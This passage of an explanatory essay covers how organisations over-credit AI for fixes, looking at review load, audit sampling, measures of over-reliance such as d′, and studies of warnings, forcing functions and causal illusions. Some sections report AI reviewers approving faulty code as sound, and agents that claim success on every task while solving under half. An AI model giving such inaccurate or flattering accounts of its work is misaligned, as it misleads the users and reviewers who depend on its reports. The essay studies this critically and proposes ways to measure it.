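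| "Created by AI" labels | Which changes the company attributes to AI | Who found the cause of the problem |
| Share of changes later reversed | How often the company undid a change | Faults that nobody has noticed or that someone repaired another way |
| Spending on AI tools | What the company paid | What it got for the money |

By the end of the study, about 90% of pull requests had the labels. He and colleagues could not see how the company assigned them. A label also doesn't show whether an agent diagnosed a fault or typed out an engineer's diagnosis, as happened in Nguyen's physics project.

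Monthly spending per developer on the main tool rose about twentyfold, from $42 in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. Pull requests rose about 1.7-fold over the same period, so AI fees per pull request rose more than tenfold.

This company was close to ideal for AI, with many new code projects and no limits on tool budgets. In projects started before 2022, the gain was only about 12% and could have been due to chance. The study therefore doesn't justify expecting a doubling at a bank with thirty-year-old software.

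### Who checked the changes?

A merged bug fix may have passed its tests without removing the fault, and code review is supposed to catch such fixes. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the number of pull requests roughly tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to check.

| Share of pull requests | Before the target | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
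| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Received a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI | about 19% | about 84% |

The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but the number they approved without comment doubled. These silent approvals resemble Intercom's assumed resolutions. The record looks the same whether a reviewer studied the change and found nothing wrong or approved it quickly because she had many more to review.

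The quality figures that He and colleagues could check didn't get worse. Developers reversed a slightly smaller share of changes than before, and AI-written changes were about as likely as others to be accepted. This is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. But the reversal figure misses faults that nobody has found yet, and the acceptance rate is a weaker sign of quality once reviewers read changes less closely.

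Other studies also show signs of strain on code review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites Duma and colleagues, who found that many AI-written pull requests get no review, and that when people are involved, they are often steering the agent rather than checking its code independently. It also cites Zhong and colleagues, who analysed 278,790 review conversations and found that people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-written code. A study by He and colleagues found no increase in rounds, but AI-written changes took about 20% longer to go from first human review to acceptance.

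### An AI reviewer can approve a fault it is able to explain

If AI now does most of the reviewing, a lot depends on how reliable an AI's approval is. Vagabond Research's newsletter article *The Bug That Shipped* describes a test in which five AI models wrote code prone to ten common kinds of failure and then reviewed their own work, over 3,000 trials. They caught the critical failure 13% of the time.

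One task was to write a routine that repeats a request when another company's service, such as a payment system, briefly stops responding. The models wrote code that waits one second before the first retry, two before the second and four before the third. That works for one customer, but every copy of the program waits for the same lengths of time, so after an outage thousands of them can retry at once and may make the recovering service fail again. The usual remedy is to make each wait slightly random. In review, the models approved the code with remarks such as "The logic is sound."

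The author then asked what would happen if 1,000 clients used the routine at once. Every model explained the failure correctly and recommended random waits. Across the test, the models diagnosed the failures every time the author asked directly what could break in production.

The author's conclusion that the models knew about the faults all along goes a little too far, because a question about 1,000 simultaneous clients is a large hint. A human reviewer who had missed the problem might also see it at once if asked the same question. The test was also one practitioner's work, and the same model wrote and reviewed all the code, so a different model might have done better as reviewer. Still, the gap between 13% and 100% is too big to ignore, and a claim such as "AI reviewed 84% of our changes" means very little unless the organisation also says what it asked the AI to look for.

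A company can cheaply test what its own AI reviewer catches by mixing changes that contain known faults with sound ones, then counting both the faults the reviewer approves and the sound changes it rejects. The second count matters because a reviewer prompted to imagine disasters may start to report them even in sound changes.

### Why organisations record fixes that nobody confirmed

Four causes come up repeatedly, and the evidence for them is uneven.

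Review load has the best support, because He and colleagues measured it directly. One would expect less thorough review to let more failed repairs through, but the reversal figures don't show this, so it is still conjecture.

Some companies do set targets for AI use. He and colleagues mention that Shopify made effective use of AI "a fundamental expectation" of every employee, and that Coinbase dismissed engineers who didn't adopt the tools. The company with the doubling target is a poor example of Goodhart's law, the often-cited principle that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Its gain followed each developer's first use of AI rather than the announcement, and the changes got bigger. Staff under pressure may still label ordinary work as AI work, or describe a doubtful fix as finished. No one has measured that at this company, and a manager whose bonus depends on the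 figure has a reason to overlook it.

A vendor paid per resolution earns more if it counts generously, but the effect on its counts is unknown. The vendor also loses business if buyers discover that they are paying for resolutions that never happened, and Intercom's cancelled charges suggest that it takes this risk seriously. A buyer has a reason to challenge false resolutions, since it pays for them, but the manager who chose the AI agent may prefer a high resolution rate to a low bill. To test whether payment per resolution inflates the count, someone would have to follow up silent customers at companies that pay this way and at similar companies that pay a flat fee.

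Unclear responsibility is the explanation with the weakest support. The finding that people steer agents instead of checking them independently suggests how it could happen. The developer assumes that the reviewer will look, the reviewer sees that an AI has already approved the change, and the AI was asked only whether the code was tidy. The developer and the reviewer can both truthfully say that the change passed review. This is a guess about how people think, because the review records show only what they did. To test it, a company could pick a random half of its repairs, name one person who must confirm that each of those faults is gone, and compare how many faults return in each half.

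### How to run the audit

An auditor should first write down what "solved" means, before anyone sees the figures. The definition should describe the customer's situation, not the conversation. For a missing parcel, a usable definition is "the parcel arrived or the customer got her money back", rather than "the customer asked for nothing more". For a software fault, it could be that the fault no longer appears under the conditions that used to produce it and nobody has reported it again within 30 days. The definition should also say who gets the credit when an employee stepped in, with a separate category for problems that the AI and a person solved together.

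Next, the auditor draws a random sample of the cases that were closed without a reply from the customer. She can settle some of them from the company's own records, such as by checking the payment system for a refund the AI agent promised. For the others, she asks customers whether the problem is gone rather than whether they were satisfied with the chat, since people can be pleased with a friendly answer that later turns out to be wrong. She should also wait until the outcome can be known, because a week is too short for a refund that takes ten days.

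The size of the sample determines how precise the answer will be. For a share p of unsolved cases in a sample of n, the usual 95% margin of error is:

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

With 30% unsolved and 100 cases, that gives the 9 points in the shop's example. Four times as many cases would halve it.

Customers who don't reply are a bigger worry than the margin of error. Suppose the auditor contacts 100 people, 60 reply, and 18 of those (30%) still have the problem. The share of all 100 who still have it could be anywhere from 18%, if the other 40 all had their problems solved, to 58%, if none did. The solved rate among the people contacted is therefore between 42% and 82%. The auditor should report that range and phone some of the 40 to narrow it.

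An organisation needs to track reopened cases by customer and problem, not just by conversation number, because a customer may phone or start a new chat about the same problem. Of the shop's 120 customers with unsolved problems, perhaps 30 return to the same chat, 40 phone, and 50 give up. A rule like Intercom's would remove only the 30 who return to the same chat, so the shop would report 62% instead of the true 53%. Matching phone calls and new messages to earlier chats would identify the 40 who phone, but the shop can find the 50 who give up only through the sample. The equivalent in software is to link a new fault report to the earlier repair of the same fault, even if a different team handles the new report under a different title.

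The last part, which companies are most likely to skip, is a comparison group. The shop could send one in ten customers, chosen at random, to the old help pages or straight to staff, and follow up both groups in the same way. Urgent cases, such as a stolen bank card, should go to whoever can deal with them fastest and stay out of the experiment. A software team could toss a coin to decide which faults its developers may use AI on. A company that has already promised the AI to everyone can introduce it one department at a time, in random order, and use the departments still waiting as the comparison.

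The auditor has to count every case that went to the AI, including those it handed over to staff. AI agents tend to keep the easy questions and pass the hard ones to people. Comparing the AI's success on the cases it kept with the staff's success on the cases they received therefore makes the AI look better than it is and the staff look worse. Comparing all cases assigned first to the AI with all cases assigned first to staff removes this bias. It also removes the opposite bias in companies where staff take the quick questions and leave the rest to the AI.

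## Measuring and reducing users' misplaced credit

An audit like the shop's shows how many problems an AI solved, but not whether its users can tell a good fix from a bad one. To test that, someone has to give users fixes of known quality and record which ones they accept.

Suppose a software company collects 200 fixes proposed by an AI agent. Its testers thoroughly check them and find that 140 are good and 60 are bad. A developer who hasn't seen the results reviews all 200 in random order. She accepts 126 of the good fixes and 36 of the bad ones.

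She accepted 36 of the 60 bad fixes, so her over-reliance is 60%. She rejected 14 of the 140 good fixes, so her under-reliance is 10%. Of the 162 fixes she accepted, 36 were bad, which is 22%.

The 22% depends on what proportion of the fixes were bad. If only 5% were bad, and she still accepted the same share of the good fixes and the same share of the bad ones, about 3% of the fixes she accepted would be bad. But she might check less carefully if she rarely found a fault. Mixing the test cases into her ordinary work is therefore better than giving her an obvious test.

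Many organisations know only how often people accept what an AI proposes, which doesn't show whether they are right to accept it. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of RisCanvi, which predicts whether prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. Officials disagree with it only 3.2% of the time, although only about two in ten of the prisoners it rates as high risk go on to reoffend. This suggests over-reliance, but the officials could be right to agree, because a prisoner with a 20% risk could still be more dangerous than most. The agreement rate alone doesn't show how often they should have disagreed.

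To measure misplaced credit as well as reliance, the company should also ask the developer, for each fix, whether the fault is gone and what removed it. The test should include some cases where the patch did nothing and an updated library removed the fault.

### More caution or better judgement?

Suppose the company warns the developer that the agent makes mistakes, then gives her 200 new fixes with the same mix of good and bad. She accepts 98 of the good ones and 18 of the bad ones. She may be no better at spotting bad fixes, even though she accepts half as many of them as before.

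Psychologists separate the two with a measure of sensitivity called d′ ("d prime"):

d′ = z(share of good fixes accepted) − z(share of bad fixes accepted)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(50%) is 0 and z(90%) is 1.282. Someone who accepts bad fixes as readily as good ones has a d′ of 0, and a higher d′ means she is better at telling them apart.

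Before the warning, her d′ was 1.282 − 0.253, or about 1.03. Afterwards it was 0.524 − (−0.524), or about 1.05.

| | Before the warning | After the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Good fixes accepted | 126 of 140 (90%) | 98 of 140 (70%) |
| Bad fixes accepted | 36 of 60 (60%) | 18 of 60 (30%) |
| Share of accepted fixes that were bad | 22% | 16% |
| Wrong decisions in total | 50 | 60 |
| d′ | 1.03 | 1.05 |

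The warning made her more cautious but hardly any better at telling good fixes from bad ones. She accepted 18 fewer bad fixes, but also 28 fewer good ones. That is worthwhile if accepting a bad fix does more than about 1.6 times as much harm as rejecting a good one. This is probably true for a payment system but not for a spelling mistake on a help page. If she had instead learned to check the agent's logs, and accepted 126 good fixes and 18 bad ones, her d′ would have risen to 1.81.

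With only 60 bad fixes, each d′ could easily be off by 0.4, so this test could miss a modest improvement. The company would need more developers, including some who get no warning, because people may improve with practice alone. The formula also assumes that good and bad fixes vary equally in how convincing they look, which may not be true.

### Students who knew the code was faulty

In *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose*, Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026) studied 917 students on an introductory programming course at the University of Auckland. The students described a small program in words, and an AI model wrote it. If the code passed a set of hidden tests, the researchers' system had the same model add a bug, then showed the student the faulty version, which ran but failed a test. For example, one program that should have counted the negative numbers in a list counted each of them twice.

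Students' next step succeeded 90% of the time when the first code they received had a planted bug, compared with 51% when the bug was the model's own mistake. Students who edited the code to remove a planted bug typically changed about four characters, compared with 24 for the model's own bugs. The researchers point out that the comparison is uneven because every planted bug was in an otherwise correct program.

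The researchers had warned the students that the AI was likely to make mistakes, and the failed tests showed them when it had, so none of these figures is an acceptance rate. The study shows that beginners can usually repair a small fault once they know it is there, but not how many faults they would have noticed on their own.

The same system could measure that with a few changes. The researchers could leave half the correct programs unchanged, hide the test results, and ask each student whether the code was ready to hand in. They would then have all four numbers needed to calculate d′.

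### Programmers who thought insecure code was secure

An older experiment did leave people to judge for themselves. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2022), Perry, Srivastava and colleagues gave 47 people, mostly students, short programming tasks in which it was easy to leave a security hole. Of these, 33 had an assistant based on Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, and the other 14 worked without it. Everyone could search the web.

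One task was to write a function that adds a student's name and age to a database. Of the 33 people with the assistant, 12 wrote code that would let an attacker run commands by entering them as a name, as did one of the 14 people without it. In another task, signing a message cryptographically, one of the 33 wrote a secure solution, compared with three of the 14.

The people with the assistant nevertheless rated their code as more secure, on average, in every task. Those whose code was insecure also trusted the AI more than those whose code was secure. One participant, unsure about a technical detail, said, "I will test this later but I'll trust my AI for now." Another tested only whether the AI's code worked, and submitted an insecure answer that had passed.

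The comparison group had 14 people, so one person changes a result by seven percentage points. When Perry and colleagues combined the tasks and adjusted for experience, the difference in security narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.056). *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024) contrasts their results with an experiment by Sandoval and colleagues, in which people with an AI assistant produced only 10% more security bugs. That experiment used the programming language C, and Perry and colleagues found no clear difference on their one C task either, so the two studies may not conflict much.

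Codex is long out of date, and so are the error rates. People with better assistants may still be overconfident, because running a program and finding that it works doesn't show whether it has a security hole.

### Asking for the user's own judgement first

One proposed remedy is to make people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Researchers call such measures cognitive forcing functions because they force people to think before accepting a suggestion. The idea came from medicine and aviation. A doctor, for example, might have to name an alternative diagnosis before settling on one.

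Agudo and colleagues describe an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, who asked people to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a plate of food. When the AI was wrong, people who gave their own answer before seeing the AI's did better than people who saw the AI's answer first. They followed the AI's answer less often, but still followed it some of the time.

Agudo's group got a less encouraging result. They asked 150 people in Spain to read witness statements about three criminal cases and rate the probability of guilt as low, medium or high. A supposed AI system rated each case too, and in the third case its rating contradicted the witness statements. Half the participants gave their own judgement and then saw the AI's rating, which they could confirm or change. The other half did the two steps in the opposite order.

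| Correct answers when the AI was wrong | Judged first | Saw the AI first |
|---|---|---|
| Own judgement, without the AI's rating on screen | 66.2% | 36.8% |
| Confirming or changing the AI's rating | 43.2% | 34.2% |

People who judged before seeing the AI's rating judged much better at first, but lost most of that advantage when they saw the wrong rating. The remaining difference of 9 points could be due to chance. In a second experiment, 260 people judged nine cases, three of which the AI had rated wrongly. When they confirmed or changed the AI's ratings, 31.3% of those who had judged first got all three of these cases right, compared with 29.5% of the others.

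Few people adopted the AI's answer. In the first experiment, 25 of the 150 did, 58 gave the right answer, and 67 chose "medium". The wrong rating seems to have made people doubt what they had read more often than it convinced them of the opposite. A developer who had correctly judged a patch to be bad might respond to a wrong rating in the same way, by marking the patch "probably fine".

Other results are mixed too. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), forcing functions have reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations have in single-decision tasks. But it also cites a study with 373 participants in which three such measures failed to reduce the influence of an AI's recommendations on predictions of whether psychiatric patients would become violent. They failed particularly among people who don't much enjoy effortful thinking, who may need the most help.

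In earlier research, the measures that reduced over-reliance most were often the ones that people found frustrating or cumbersome, as *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes. Developers who have to write a diagnosis before every AI suggestion may soon enter "don't know" instead.

Agudo and colleagues suggest that the person should decide first, the AI should give a second opinion, and someone else should settle any disagreement. This would take a lot of work for ordinary repairs, but it suits decisions as serious as a prisoner's release.

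Even if writing down a first judgement doesn't improve the final decision, it also gives users a record of what they thought before consulting the AI. If the router's owner writes "neighbours' networks?" before she opens the chat, she will later have evidence that the diagnosis was hers. If she writes "broken cable" and the chatbot's suggestion of a new channel works, she will know that it contributed something she had missed.

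### Explanations that are quicker to check

On average, explanations haven't made AI systems easier to judge, though many designers hoped they would. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, cite a meta-analysis that found no significant effect of explanations on how well people and AI systems perform together. Some studies found that explanations made people more likely to accept wrong answers.

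The average may hide a difference between kinds of explanation. *AI Watchdog* summarises five studies by Vasconcelos and colleagues, with 731 participants in all, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem without it. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes this as a trade-off in which people check when checking is easier or more worthwhile than trusting.

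For example, suppose 30% of an agent's fixes are bad, and accepting a bad one wastes an hour. A developer who accepts every fix unread then loses an average of 18 minutes per fix. If verifying the explanation takes 25 minutes, she would lose more time by checking, so it's reasonable to accept the fix unread. If verifying takes 3 minutes and always reveals a bad fix, it saves her an average of about 15 minutes per fix. But if only 4% of the fixes are bad, accepting them unread wastes an average of 2.4 minutes per fix, which is less time than even the 3-minute check takes.

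Some over-reliance may therefore be a sensible use of time. Telling people to be more careful won't change whether checking is worth their time, but making the check easier will, and so will giving the person who accepts a mistake more to lose from it. Over-reliance stops being sensible when someone else bears the consequences, as when a developer saves three minutes by skipping a check and a customer loses an hour.

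This also suggests that a useful explanation of a fix would include a test the user can do. For example, a chatbot could tell the router's owner to open the router's log, which will show that the provider's signal was still present at each failure if the channel is to blame. She can check this in a minute, whereas a fluent paragraph about radio interference gives her nothing to check. In software, the equivalent is a short test that fails without the patch and passes with it.

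*AI Watchdog* mentions two other results that fit this account. People checked an AI's data analysis better when the interface split it into smaller goals and assumptions that they could edit. In another study, people relied less on wrong answers when they saw part of the AI's solution than when they saw no explanation, and least when they saw the complete solution. A shorter explanation is not always easier to check, because the user may have to work out the missing steps.

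### Warnings and stated uncertainty

Warnings take almost no effort to add, and most chatbots already carry one. Vicente and Matute tested whether warnings work, using an invented disease and a supposed AI. They showed 175 students images of tissue made up of dark and light cells, and the students used the more common colour to decide whether each patient was ill. The AI gave correct advice on 50 of the 60 images. It was wrong on the other ten, which all had 40% dark cells and 60% light ones.

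Before they started, some students read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, others read that 80% were correct, and the rest read nothing about its accuracy. After the 60 images, the researchers switched off the AI and had the students classify more images.

| What students read | Errors on the misleading kind of image, with the AI | Errors on the same kind, without the AI |
|---|---|---|
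| "20% … are wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| "80% … are correct" | 20% | 13% |
| Nothing | 29% | 19% |

Students who read that the AI was "20% wrong" made the fewest mistakes, even though "80% correct" means the same thing. But the only clear difference was between students who read "20% wrong" and students who read nothing, and it appeared only in the second half of the AI's images. The gap between the two wordings could be due to chance, and the researchers cite earlier work by Kim and Song in which the wording made no difference.

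The students who had read the warning rejected more bad advice without making noticeably more errors where the AI was right. So, unlike the developer in the invented example, they seem to have become better at telling good advice from bad. A reminder to look was probably enough in this task because anyone who looked could see which colour was more common. It won't help a developer much if she would need an hour to understand the code that contains the fault.

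Knowing how often an AI is wrong may not be enough either. The students who read nothing about the AI's accuracy later estimated that 22% of its advice had been wrong, which was closer to the true 17% than the other groups' estimates. Yet these students had followed the bad advice most often.

The second and third experiments used a general warning about errors and bias. In the second, students who read the warning were less likely to keep repeating the AI's mistake after the researchers switched the AI off. In the third, the warning made little difference while the AI was giving advice, and people who had both the AI and the warning made more errors than people who worked without the AI.

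*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* also recommends slowing users down with disclaimers or an extra click at critical decisions. These may make people more cautious, but an extra click before every fix doesn't help them tell which fixes to doubt.

An AI could do that by stating its confidence in each fix, and a company can use d′ to measure how well those statements separate good fixes from bad ones. Suppose an agent calls itself "confident" about 120 of the 140 good fixes and 20 of the 60 bad ones. Its label has a d′ of 1.50, so the developer in the example, whose own d′ was 1.03, would do better by accepting only the fixes marked "confident". If the agent is instead confident about 133 of the good fixes and 54 of the bad ones, the d′ is only 0.36 and she should ignore the label. An agent that reports success after every task gives her no information about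 which fixes are good.

Vicente and Matute gave people one error rate for the whole system, so their results don't show how people would respond to a confidence label on each answer. Users might ignore an accurate label, or follow an inaccurate one because it looks precise. A trial could test this by giving some users fixes with labels and others the same fixes without them.

### Reports that lead to the evidence

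An agent can also attach the evidence to its report, so that "all tests passed" links to the full test output and "I updated the settings page" links to the changed lines. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, argues that a reviewer can seem ineffective only because the interface hid the evidence she needed. In a large organisation, where no one person can inspect the whole system, she may have no other way to get that evidence.

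Jarmak also describes 1,750 attempts at programming tasks in which one model submitted work every time but solved the problem only 44% of the time. A reviewer who knew only that the model had submitted something could not have told whether the work was good.

The argument seems sound, and the five studies of explanations support it indirectly, since a link makes checking easier. But *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* reviews engineering practice and does not test whether such links change what people believe. The links could even increase misplaced credit. A report full of them looks well supported, so a busy developer may accept it without opening any.

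To test this, a company could add links to a random half of the reports its developers review, with the same known mix of good and bad fixes in each half. It should record how often developers open the links and which fixes they accept. Some of the reports on bad fixes should link to real evidence about the wrong thing, such as a health check on the old version of a service. If developers accept fewer bad fixes and just as many good ones when links are present, the links are helping them judge the fixes. If they accept more of both, the links are only making the reports more convincing.

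Whoever builds the system that stores the records does most of the work. Automated checkers such as FaithDetector could reduce the reader's share by pointing to the record behind each doubtful claim, but someone still has to open that record.

### Teaching people to ask what happens without the treatment

These remedies help people judge an AI's answer or report, but do little for the router's owner who credits the new channel when the restart fixed the fault. She needs to ask how often the connection comes back without a new channel, and there is good evidence that people can learn to ask that kind of question.

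In *Implementation and Assessment of an Intervention to Debias Adolescents against Causal Illusions*, Barberia, Blanco and colleagues (2013) describe a workshop of about 80 minutes that aimed to make students aged around 14 less prone to seeing cause and effect where there is none. The instructors first tricked the students by attaching a small piece of ordinary ferrite to each student's wrist and saying that this new material improved physical and mental performance. The students solved mazes while wearing it, with nothing to compare their speed against. They then did some physical exercises, always first without the ferrite and then with it, so that any benefit from practice would look like a benefit of the ferrite.

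The instructors then taught the students to compare success rates with and without a product under otherwise similar conditions. They asked the students what was wrong with the ferrite tests, and finally admitted that the ferrite did nothing.

To measure the effect, the researchers had the students try two invented drugs on 40 imaginary patients each. With one drug, 75% of patients recovered whether or not they took it. With the other, 75% recovered if they took it and 12.5% if they didn't. Half the students did this before the workshop and half after.

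| Average effectiveness rating (0–100) | Useless drug | Working drug |
|---|---|---|
| Students tested before the workshop | 61.7 | 70.3 |
| Students tested after the workshop | 30.6 | 71.8 |

Students who had taken the workshop rated the working drug as highly as those who had not yet taken it (second column), even though they had just learned that their teachers had tricked them. The gap between their ratings of the two drugs was 41 points, compared with 9 for the other students. They had become better at telling the drugs apart, whereas the developer just became more sceptical after her warning.

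Part of the improvement came from how the students tested the drugs. Those who had taken the workshop gave the useless drug to 56% of patients instead of 75%, so they saw more people recover without it. But they also gave the working drug to 66% of patients instead of 86%. Out of 40 patients, that means about eight fewer treated and, on average, five fewer recoveries. Such a loss is small when someone is testing a fix for a slow laptop, but with a serious illness it is a reason to leave the experiment to a proper trial.

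The researchers tested only 60 students, immediately after the workshop. Researchers have since reported lasting benefits from a larger programme of the same kind.

### Does it help to pay people to be right?

A workshop both teaches people a method and gives them a reason to care. In *Reducing the causal illusion*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2025) tried to separate the two, again using an invented drug that did nothing. In each of their first two experiments, with about 200 people each, they offered some participants a bonus of up to £2 for an accurate rating, on top of a £1 fee. The bonus made no detectable difference, whether people heard about it before seeing any patients or just before giving their rating.

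In a third experiment with another 200 people, the researchers replaced the money with a short written explanation that described the usual mistake and told participants to compare recoveries with and without the drug. This lowered their ratings modestly, and the benefit was clear only among people who had been told they had plenty of the drug. Those with a limited supply already used it less and had weaker illusions.

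It seems that people who want to be right still need to know what to compare. But the written explanation also changed the participants' task from curing as many patients as possible to finding out whether the drug worked. Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that this new goal may explain some of the improvement. In practice, someone whose computer has broken down wants it fixed and may not care why it started working again, and a paragraph of advice might not change that.

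### When a treatment has a cost

People also test a treatment more fairly if they have a reason to leave it out sometimes. Blanco, Barberia and Matute (2014), in *The Lack of Side Effects of an Ineffective Treatment*, asked 74 psychology students to treat 50 imaginary patients, 70% of whom would recover with or without the drug. They told about half the students that the drug caused a severe and permanent rash. Those students used it about 34 percentage points less often than the others and rated it about 22 points less effective.

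The difference in use explained the whole difference in ratings, so a known side effect weakened the illusion without any teaching. But the researchers tested only a useless drug. A side effect could lead people to give up a drug that works before they have seen enough of its benefits, so adding an artificial drawback is a risky way to reduce the illusion.

A chatbot's advice usually has no side effects to make users hold off trying it. When a fault is minor and often clears by itself, the chatbot could produce the same delay without the harm by suggesting that users wait ten minutes before trying anything.

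The experiments with the workshop, the bonus and the rash all used invented medicines, not AI, so they don't show whether the same training changes what people believe about a chatbot. The lesson might carry over easily, since comparing faults with and without advice uses the same calculation as comparing patients with and without a drug. But it might not, because a chatbot gives a convincing explanation with its advice, and the invented medicines came without one.

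Researchers could easily adapt this test by showing trained and untrained people a series of router faults, letting them decide each time whether to ask the chatbot, and then asking how much it had helped. In one version, 75% of the faults would clear whether or not people asked. In the other, 75% would clear when they asked and 12.5% when they didn't. If the training works, trained people would rate the chatbot as less helpful than untrained people do in the first version, and equally helpful in the second.
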